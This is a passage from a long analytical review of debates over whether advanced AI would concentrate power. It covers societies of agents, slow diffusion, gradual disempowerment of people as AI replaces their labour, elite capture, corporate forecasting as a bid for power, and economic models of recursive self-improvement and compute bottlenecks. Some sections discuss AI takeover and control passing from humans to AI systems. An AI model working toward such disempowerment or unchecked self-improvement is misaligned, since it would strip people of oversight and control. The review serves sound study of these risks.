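Christiano's argument is about how many projects would have powerful AI, whereas *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the idea that advanced AI would be a single mind. The three, who work with a research team at Google, think every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new form of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. They expect the next explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

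They find a small version of this in current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. In earlier experiments with colleagues, they found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, simulate discussions in which different points of view question and correct one another. They then strengthened this behaviour and concluded that it helps cause the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Models also develop more of it when their training rewards only correct answers, without being taught it directly.

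These experiments are good evidence that disagreement helps models reason, but they do not show that power would be divided. All the points of view exist inside one model, and whoever runs the model chooses the question. A very large society of agents that split into copies, divide a task and recombine their results might still work for one customer, and a single company could own ten million agents that debate and check one another.

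Evans and colleagues themselves give examples of many minds under unified control. They observe that a corporation or state contains many people but can act as one body. Their example of intelligence beyond the individual is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain-recording system without understanding its role in the economy. Many scribes shared the thinking, but this did not give them control of the grain. Temples and palaces kept many such records, which helped their rulers collect and distribute what other people grew.

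Evans had made a similar point about AI five years earlier, as a co-author of *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). The paper described intelligence as social and relational, but warned that the dominant approach to AI tended to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. If both claims are correct, the social nature of intelligence does not prevent concentrated power.

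Ownership of computing equipment matters too. Three companies already own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a trillion agents could serve many customers while running on equipment owned by a few companies. Customers might direct their own agents from day to day, and competition or the law might stop the owners from interfering. If neither did, the owners could raise prices, cut off an opponent's agents or reserve the best models for themselves.

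The most useful part of Evans and colleagues' argument is their proposal that different parts of government have AI systems with distinct values that check one another and private companies. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI could assess whether a system used by the executive met constitutional standards. They doubt that a financial regulator relying on business-school graduates with spreadsheets could detect collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms. These checks would divide power only if each institution had adequate AI that its opponents could not secretly control, and having many agents does not guarantee this.

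### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that developing a very capable AI is only an early stage in gaining power over the world, and that later stages take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

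They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and reject a fast takeoff. But their argument about diffusion doesn't depend on AI progress stopping. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the effects would be gradual even if capabilities continued to advance rapidly. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

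For example, an AI might discover a promising drug in a day, but a clinical trial must still follow patients for long enough to see its effects. People may also take a long time to adopt AI once it is available. The guide reports that almost a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of delaying its modernisation are obvious.

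Better AI might shorten some of these delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that AI could adapt itself to an organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, in which case the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan tells Cotra that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of this learning has to happen inside organisations doing real work. Cotra asks whether AI could instead apply what it had learned in areas where data is easier to collect. If it could, companies would need less time to train AI on each new job, but they would still have to deal with laws, liability and people who opposed the change.

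A stronger objection is that a developer seeking power does not need the whole economy to adopt its AI. It can use the AI in its own research, or to attack someone else's computers, without waiting for hospitals or airports to modernise. Slow diffusion could even help such a developer, because the governments and companies it threatened might not yet have good defences. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures might lag behind very rapid progress, and that political elites might use a temporary increase in their power to capture institutions.

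Wide access to AI can also protect people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that secret or privileged access to the best AI could help someone target key decision-makers with persuasion, but argues that wider access would probably help preserve checks on power. It adds that defences might improve as quickly as threats in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. This protection would depend on whether defenders had the AI and used it.

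Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience (strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls such attempts brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Narayanan and Kapoor also see wider access to powerful AI as a way to prevent concentrated power. They count such concentration among the risks of normal technology, so they don't claim that slow diffusion alone would keep power divided.

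### How the 2026 version changes the argument

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. It charts opinions about AI by how seriously people take the technology's potential to transform society and how seriously they take obstacles outside the technology. Many AI executives, and some of their strongest critics, believe in the potential and ignore the obstacles. Defenders of existing institutions often do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. In drug development, that means asking whether testing can be made faster and more efficient instead of just observing that clinical trials are slow.

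They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and treat recursive self-improvement as something to measure. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the open-ended research papers that frontier AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer systems, so they do not regard the result as permanent.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, rivals of the leader in AI could use similar models, and so could governments and companies that might need to resist the leader. But availability depends partly on what developers decide to release. A company could sell last year's model to everyone and use this year's only in its own laboratory, which would give it exclusive access to its best AI.

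Narayanan is also sceptical that automating research tasks would by itself cause an explosion. In a note about a chart of automation at Anthropic, he points to software companies where AI now writes almost all the code. These companies release software moderately faster but still need people, and the benefits for users remain unclear. He expects something similar in research, with AI doing any task that people can specify and people doing the hard-to-define work between tasks. This division of work would limit the speed of progress and keep humans in control.

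He makes an exception for "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed process that leaves humans too few opportunities to intervene. He thinks this could upset the balance between human and machine control, and considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a developer uses. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the normal-technology framework is correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity. The guide also says the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. These are large concessions because the argument about one winner mostly concerns that case.

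### Which step each author denies

The critics reject different steps of the argument for a single winner.

| Author | 1. Research accelerates sharply | 2. The capability lead widens | 3. Rivals cannot copy or catch up | 4. The lead brings control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Accepts very fast growth across the economy | Denies | Denies | His case does not depend on this |
| Caplan | Doubts that superintelligence will arrive | Denies a dramatic advantage | Expects decentralised progress | His case does not depend on this |
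| Christiano in 2018 | Accepts | Denies a sudden, overwhelming gap | Expects rivals with slightly weaker AI | Doubts it, because weaker AI will have strengthened everyone else |
| Evans and colleagues | Accept, but expect it to involve many minds | Many minds do not settle this | Many minds do not settle this | Want institutions that prevent it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 | Doubt it, but do not rely on that doubt | Their case does not depend on this | Their case does not depend on this | Deny that capability is enough |
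| Kapoor and colleagues in 2026 | Treat it as an open question | Their case does not depend on this | Expect capable models to remain widely available | Deny that capability is enough |

Only the two positions that include Narayanan and Kapoor directly deny the fourth step no matter how large the capability lead is. The others mostly argue that a large enough lead would not arise, or that people could build institutions to limit its effects.

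Some of these objections conflict, so they do not simply add up to a stronger case. Christiano's 2018 argument relies on weaker AI spreading quickly enough to prepare the world for stronger AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, which would make it harder for a leader to transform the economy but might also leave the leader's opponents poorly prepared. Both arguments could hold if armed forces, governments and cybersecurity teams adopted AI much faster than hospitals and most businesses. Otherwise, anyone who expects slow adoption to limit the leader has to explain why it would not also weaken the leader's opponents.

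## The view that power can concentrate without a sudden jump

Hanson, Christiano and the other critics of the single-winner prediction mostly dispute that one developer would pull far ahead. But even if several companies stayed level with one another for decades while AI improved steadily, voters and workers might end up with little influence over the companies or their own governments.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how power could concentrate without a sudden jump. According to the paper, people keep institutions working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because economies, governments and cultures have always depended on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because they have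 never seen a society without it.

### When institutions stop needing people

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of it, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because strangers earn a living growing, shipping and serving it, and because the buyer earns money doing other work that people want. If AI took over the useful work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

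Power can concentrate this way without anyone planning it. A company whose managers check every decision its AI makes may lose business to one whose managers don't. An AI workforce is also easier to expand than a human one, since copying an AI takes only computing power, whereas training a person takes years. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Students who expect AI to take over a profession may stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

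Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideologies that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out, because the communities that held them failed. If AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves, an ideology might survive however much it harmed people.

People could lose influence while growing richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose the economy becomes ten times larger while the share that people direct falls from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. People would have more than twice as much to spend, but four-fifths of the economy would be outside their control. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

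### A state that lives on AI profits

Government budgets illustrate how being needed protects people. Suppose a government gets 90 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and 10 from taxes on AI profits. A general strike that stops half of all human work costs it about 45 dollars. Now suppose AI takes over most jobs, so that 90 dollars come from taxes on AI profits and 10 from taxes on people. The same strike costs the government only 5 dollars, provided the AI companies can operate without the strikers.

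The government also has less to gain from helping its citizens. A school programme that costs 3 dollars and raises wages by 10 per cent brings in about 9 dollars of extra tax when the government depends on workers, but only about 1 dollar when it depends on AI. A government that cared only about revenue would pay for the programme at first and cancel it after the shift to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to citizens because they needed citizens' taxes, labour and military service. They compare a state funded by AI with "rentier states", which rely largely on income from sources such as oil. Rulers of rentier states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army while asking little of everyone else.

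Kulveit and colleagues warn that sharing AI revenue among citizens might prevent poverty but make people politically weaker. Citizens who once funded the government through taxes would depend on it for their income, and officials could threaten to cut off opponents' payments.

The government might still fear a revolt, but obedient automated forces and better surveillance could also help it prevent or suppress one. The report on AI-enabled coups raises the same concern, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to plot a coup.

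The comparison with oil does not show who would gain the leverage that workers lost. Oil states usually control their oil, whereas private companies might own the AI that funds the government. The companies' owners could demand favours in return for staying if they could easily move their operations abroad, but officials would have more leverage than the owners if they could seize the data centres.

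### How a small elite could gain control

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how a country like the United States could keep its elections while a small elite took control. In this scenario, political parties use AI to help choose their candidates, and the technology companies that supply the AI bias it towards candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and major investments, and influence what the public believes.

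Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hadshar expects people to lose the leverage that their labour gives them. Wealth would also become easier to turn into power. A billionaire who wants 100,000 people to work on a project must find, persuade and coordinate them, and many of them may object to the work. With AI, the billionaire could instead buy enough computing power to run 100,000 copies of a model.

Hadshar also discusses the "intelligence curse", other writers' term for the danger that governments funded by AI will neglect their people. She compares it with the effect of natural resources on politics. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a democracy and the others mostly are not. Norway's strong democratic institutions, which existed before the oil money arrived, may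 have protected it. But Norway also depends much less on oil, so it is unclear from these cases which difference mattered. If it was the level of dependence, Norway's example gives little reason for optimism about AI, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objects that retired and unemployed people can still vote, and that societies have come to value political equality for its own sake. Hadshar agrees that the United States is unlikely to take away the vote. But she says that most people in the world do not live in democracies, and that AI that produces much of what people read could change their values quickly. She does not want everyone's political rights to depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

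Qureshi's example of pensioners shows that individuals can keep their rights without working. It is weaker evidence about a whole population that doesn't work, because pensioners live in countries whose governments still need workers. Qureshi suggests that democratic values might last for a while after automation, but that a later generation of rulers might wonder why they should keep listening to everyone else.

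Hadshar's account still depends partly on differences in AI capability. She expects fairly large gaps between developers even without a major intelligence explosion, and she expects delays in deployment to leave some organisations far better equipped than others. She thinks a fairly broad set of organisations might become the new rulers if the gaps were smaller. A handful of people would be more likely to take control if the gaps were larger and small groups also seized power inside the leading organisations.

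One reader commenting on Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* suggests that AI will greatly increase economies of scale, because copies of one system can work together more easily than people can. Hadshar replies that this would produce extreme concentration only if one actor also had much better AI than the others. Otherwise, several countries could each build an enormous organisation, and none would dominate. The gradual argument therefore explains how the public could lose power to an elite better than it explains how one company could defeat all the others.

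Another commenter is more hopeful, because each additional luxury benefits a person less. Someone who owned a galaxy could satisfy every selfish wish with a tiny part of it, so even mild altruism might lead them to use most of it for others. This is a reason to expect generous rulers, but the people who depended on them would have no way to make them stay generous.

### Power in few human hands, or in none

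Kulveit and colleagues also worry that power could pass from people to AI systems, leaving even the elite without control. Suppose AI makes all the important decisions at ten large companies. If the ten chief executives can still make their companies change course, then those ten people hold the power. But if any executive who overrules the AI soon loses customers and then their job, the executives have little power. The AI systems need not have a common plan. Each might do exactly what its owner asked, while together they produced an economy that no human wanted.

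The remedies differ too. Splitting the ten companies into a hundred would spread power more widely if executives controlled the AI, but if competition was forcing executives to follow the AI, a hundred companies might compete harder and have less freedom. Hadshar reports that some defend concentrated power as the only way to prevent an AI takeover, though others think human and AI takeovers would be about equally bad.

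People might also hand decisions to AI on purpose. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI. Amodei responded that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. His answer doesn't rule out voters delegating particular decisions, which would be compatible with human control as long as voters could take those decisions back.

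### Society's reaction and the "social singularity"

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) says he thinks people would resist long before they became powerless. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing many ways in which lost influence leads to further losses, but no reactions that slow the process. English textile workers, the Luddites, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike to demand rules about AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the process to differ between places, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies.

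His criticism is partly right, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution. They expect automated security forces to make both less effective, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička's historical examples are not very encouraging either, because he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Timing also matters a great deal, since in the budget example workers who strike early cost the government 45 dollars, while those who wait until AI has taken most jobs cost it only 5.

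Jedlička proposes separating the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a social rupture that people cause because they expect the technological one. Beliefs about the future can change it, as when customers who expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money, causing it to fail. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If enough people believed that an intelligence explosion was near, they might force governments to stop the research that would cause it.

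A social singularity requires a reaction powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Ordinary protest or regulatory delay is not enough. Jedlička thinks current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, though they may grow.

He accepts that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that existing rulers might grow stronger if they suppressed the unrest. This makes his theory hard to test, since both years of calm and a sudden revolt would fit it. It also leaves uncertain whether unrest would disperse or concentrate power. A frightened legislature might break up the AI companies, or it might give a president emergency control over them.

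### Forecasts as bids for power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks expecting superintelligence mostly helps the companies building it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), he calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". Company leaders say that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, and that it could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. If people accept this, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only who should. The leaders can then present themselves as the responsible choice and say they need huge investments and little interference to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

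Such a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Investors put money into the leading companies, researchers join them, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own industry. Other kinds of AI research then get less money and fewer people. The companies and their investors keep the profits if superintelligence arrives, but O'Sullivan expects the public to bear much of the cost of unneeded data centres if it doesn't.

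His best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board had the formal authority, but employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. This is good evidence that money and staff could defeat a board set up to restrain the company, but weaker evidence that talk of superintelligence was responsible, since employees might defend a popular chief executive at any valuable company.

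O'Sullivan also argues that fears about future AI divert regulators from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked by the time O'Sullivan wrote. The order put its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models. This counts against part of his argument, because if company leaders warned about superintelligence to avoid regulation, their warnings had partly backfired.

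The historian and philosopher Émile Torres objects mainly to the lack of public consent. In September 2026, Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* set out their argument that companies that expect to transform and perhaps end everyone's lives are practising tyranny if they go ahead without asking. Torres recalls Altman saying in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governing board, but OpenAI never did. Torres also expects that whoever controlled superintelligence could entrench their position permanently.

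Torres cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey as evidence of public opposition. Half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The survey shows widespread unease, but it does not establish Torres's view that voters would probably end the whole project, because people can worry about a technology and still want better medicines from it.

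O'Sullivan treats superintelligence as speculation that distracts from real problems. Torres takes the danger seriously. Tangermann reports in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* that Torres has argued superintelligence could wipe out humanity. So a critic can object to the companies' power without doubting their forecasts, and if the forecasts are right, the public has an even stronger claim to be consulted.

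### Sincere warning and self-interest

A claim can be true even if the speaker benefits from people believing it. Good and Vinge predicted superhuman machines long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. According to a more recent analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Anthropic was right to warn about recursive self-improvement but understated the risks.

Amodei's writings only partly fit O'Sullivan's description. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the coming period "turbulent and inevitable", the kind of language O'Sullivan criticises. But he also says the belief that doom is inevitable is false and self-fulfilling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and societies choose, although he still thinks halting AI development would be infeasible and undesirable. He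 therefore treats how people build powerful AI as a choice, but not whether they build it.

He has also asked for limits on his own industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposes to slow the improvement of AI in three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support;
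- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and, by November, had begun working with such evaluators. The other steps depend on agreement. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped too. A sincere leader might set this condition because stopping alone could hand the lead to someone less careful, but an insincere leader might also set it, confident that the others would never agree.

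Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who are there only at a company's invitation might earn a fraction of what its employees do, and would eventually want jobs there.

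Evidence can help distinguish sincere leaders from self-interested ones only if one kind is more likely to produce it. A costly act is therefore often better evidence than a speech, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose nine in ten sincere leaders would publicly ask for regulation, and so would six in ten who only wanted an advantage. If you began undecided, hearing such a request should make you about 60 per cent confident that the leader was sincere. Now suppose three in ten sincere leaders would delay a very profitable model without waiting for competitors, compared with two in a hundred of the others. If you again began undecided, seeing a leader do this should make you about 94 per cent confident. Not seeing it should lower your confidence only to about 42 per cent, since most sincere leaders would not act alone either.

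Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. To judge this, outsiders would need to know which products it delayed or withheld, for how long, and what it expected to earn from them. Internal plans would be strong evidence of self-interest if they showed that executives expected a safety rule to exclude competitors and did not believe the danger they described.

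His November proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. How much Anthropic would give up under these limits depends on what it expects to happen without them. Suppose its AI is 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival's, and the law allows each company's AI to double in capability at most once a year. If both companies improve at the maximum rate, the ratio stays at 1.2. Anthropic would give up a great deal if it had expected self-improvement to raise its lead to fourfold, but the law would protect it if it had expected the rival to overtake it. A better test would be whether Anthropic supported rules that clearly helped its competitors, such as a fixed ceiling on capability that would let them catch up.

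Even a sincere leader could gain too much power by persuading everyone else to trust them. In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly could set the pace without deciding whether Amodei was sincere, but it would still need governments to make the companies obey.

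## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough

Proposals to set a pace for AI matter most if AI research could otherwise accelerate sharply, which is the first step in the argument for a single winner. AI systems already help build their successors. Better AI speeds up progress by adding research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort to find, which slows progress down.

### A model with a threshold

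Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which AI researchers each write one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. One AI researcher needs two months to write them, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

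An equation makes this general. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning training methods, model designs, data and everything else apart from the chips. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = Rᵃ × A⁻ᵇ.

The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to efficiency A. In suitable units, the growth rate of A is then Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. This rate rises over time if a is greater than b, falls if a is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal, which makes growth exponential.

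If a = 1, each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻¹ times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long when b = 0.8 and 1.19 times when b = 1.25. The two cases below start with a doubling that takes one month.

| Doubling | Months it takes if b = 0.8 | Months it takes if b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| 3rd | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| 5th | 0.57 | 2.00 |
| 10th | 0.29 | 4.76 |

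In the first case, growth is hyperbolic and all the doublings happen within about 7.7 months. In the second, progress slows from the start, but the software is more than 100 times better after a year. The threshold therefore determines whether acceleration sustains itself, but software can improve enormously even if progress later fizzles out.

An explosion can also start slowly. If b = 0.8 but the first doubling takes a year, software is about 12 times better after three years, compared with 8 times under steady yearly doubling. Few people would notice that an explosion had begun. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guesses that fully automating the research might cut this to a month or two. The argument about power depends on that guess as much as on the exponents.

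### Estimates from past research

The ratio a/b is the return to research, or the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Acceleration requires a return above 1. When growth is steady, researchers can estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort, even while people are still doing the research.

Forethought relies on estimates of this kind from the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures cover only efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise them to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training, which gives a return of about 1 to 4. They then lower that to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made all this progress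 while their supply of computing power was growing. Each upward adjustment could be as large as a factor of two, and together the adjustments may affect the result more than the measurements do.

A single measure of software also does not distinguish better researchers from more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, complains that in a standard model, enough first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. Both must improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, research is eventually held up by the tasks that people still have to do, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over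 more tasks, with less computing for each.

He measures capability with a "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every four to seven months. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95 per cent ranges for both extend well below 1. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations.

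The model behind that figure leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, and covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking, so the figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure. When Tadepalli sorted his simulations by the assumed rate of efficiency progress, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

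*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines whether the AI of 2026 is already past the threshold. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On the paper's figures, doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, that increase must roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent a point. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. If AI gave them no advantage at the start of this period, the gain was about 9 per cent a point, and doubling software efficiency raises productivity by only about 50 per cent.

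The survey probably overstates the gain, which would make the feedback even weaker. But 9 per cent is an average, and if almost all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent, above the threshold. According to the paper, the effect is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

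### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI researchers can think of ideas quickly, but they test many of them by training models, which takes computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, testing may limit how fast research can go. Suppose research effort equals 2/(1/K + 1/L), where K is computing power for experiments and L is the number of researchers, and both start at 1. With K fixed, ten times as many researchers raise effort from 1 to only about 1.8, and adding more can never raise it above 2.

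Whether research works like this depends on the elasticity of substitution, the measure that Nordhaus applied to the whole economy. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing and designing their experiments better. If it is below 1, as in the example, extra researchers soon achieve very little. A software explosion on fixed chips would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025) find this implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

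They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other, and gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew. If a useful experiment must be close in size to the best current model, each experiment became more expensive, and companies kept paying for them. On that assumption the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

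So the same data support opposite conclusions, and they consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the definitions may differ. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

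Forethought suggests several ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on improvements that need little computing. They could also learn from small models, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. More efficient software would also reduce the computing each experiment needs. But this wouldn't help if experiments must keep up with the largest models, because the same efficiency gains make those models more powerful. The question is then how reliably researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

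Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make the intermediate assumption that computing contributes two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computing then raises effort by only 26 per cent, which cuts the return to a third of its former value. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to find out how much the budget matters, which is a much better test than comparing four companies over a decade.

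| Estimate | Return to research (acceleration needs more than 1) | Treatment of scarce computing |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, before allowing for fixed chips | About 1 to 4 | Ignores it |
| Forethought, after allowing for fixed chips | About 0.5 to 2 | Rough adjustment |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) | Leaves out experiments and training |
| Tadepalli, capability | 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) | Leaves out experiments and training |
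| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, full feedback loop | A little under 0.6, from its figures | Only through past data |
| Ho and Whitfill | About 0.3, from their growth rates | Computing has two-thirds of the weight |

The estimates that account most fully for limited computing power tend to be the lowest. None of these estimates can establish what a real company could do, because it would keep buying chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently doubled about every seven months. A laboratory limited by experiments could still speed up as it got more chips, though not at the pace of software that improves in days.

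The largest training runs last for months, which could slow an explosion. Forethought replies that a company could split a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, putting ten times as much effective computing into the next model and still finishing in a third of the time. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, provided that each generation of models brought gains large enough to split in this way.

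### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could continue for long enough to support the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI might reach roughly human-level intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow. Each reason looks somewhat different at the end of 2026.

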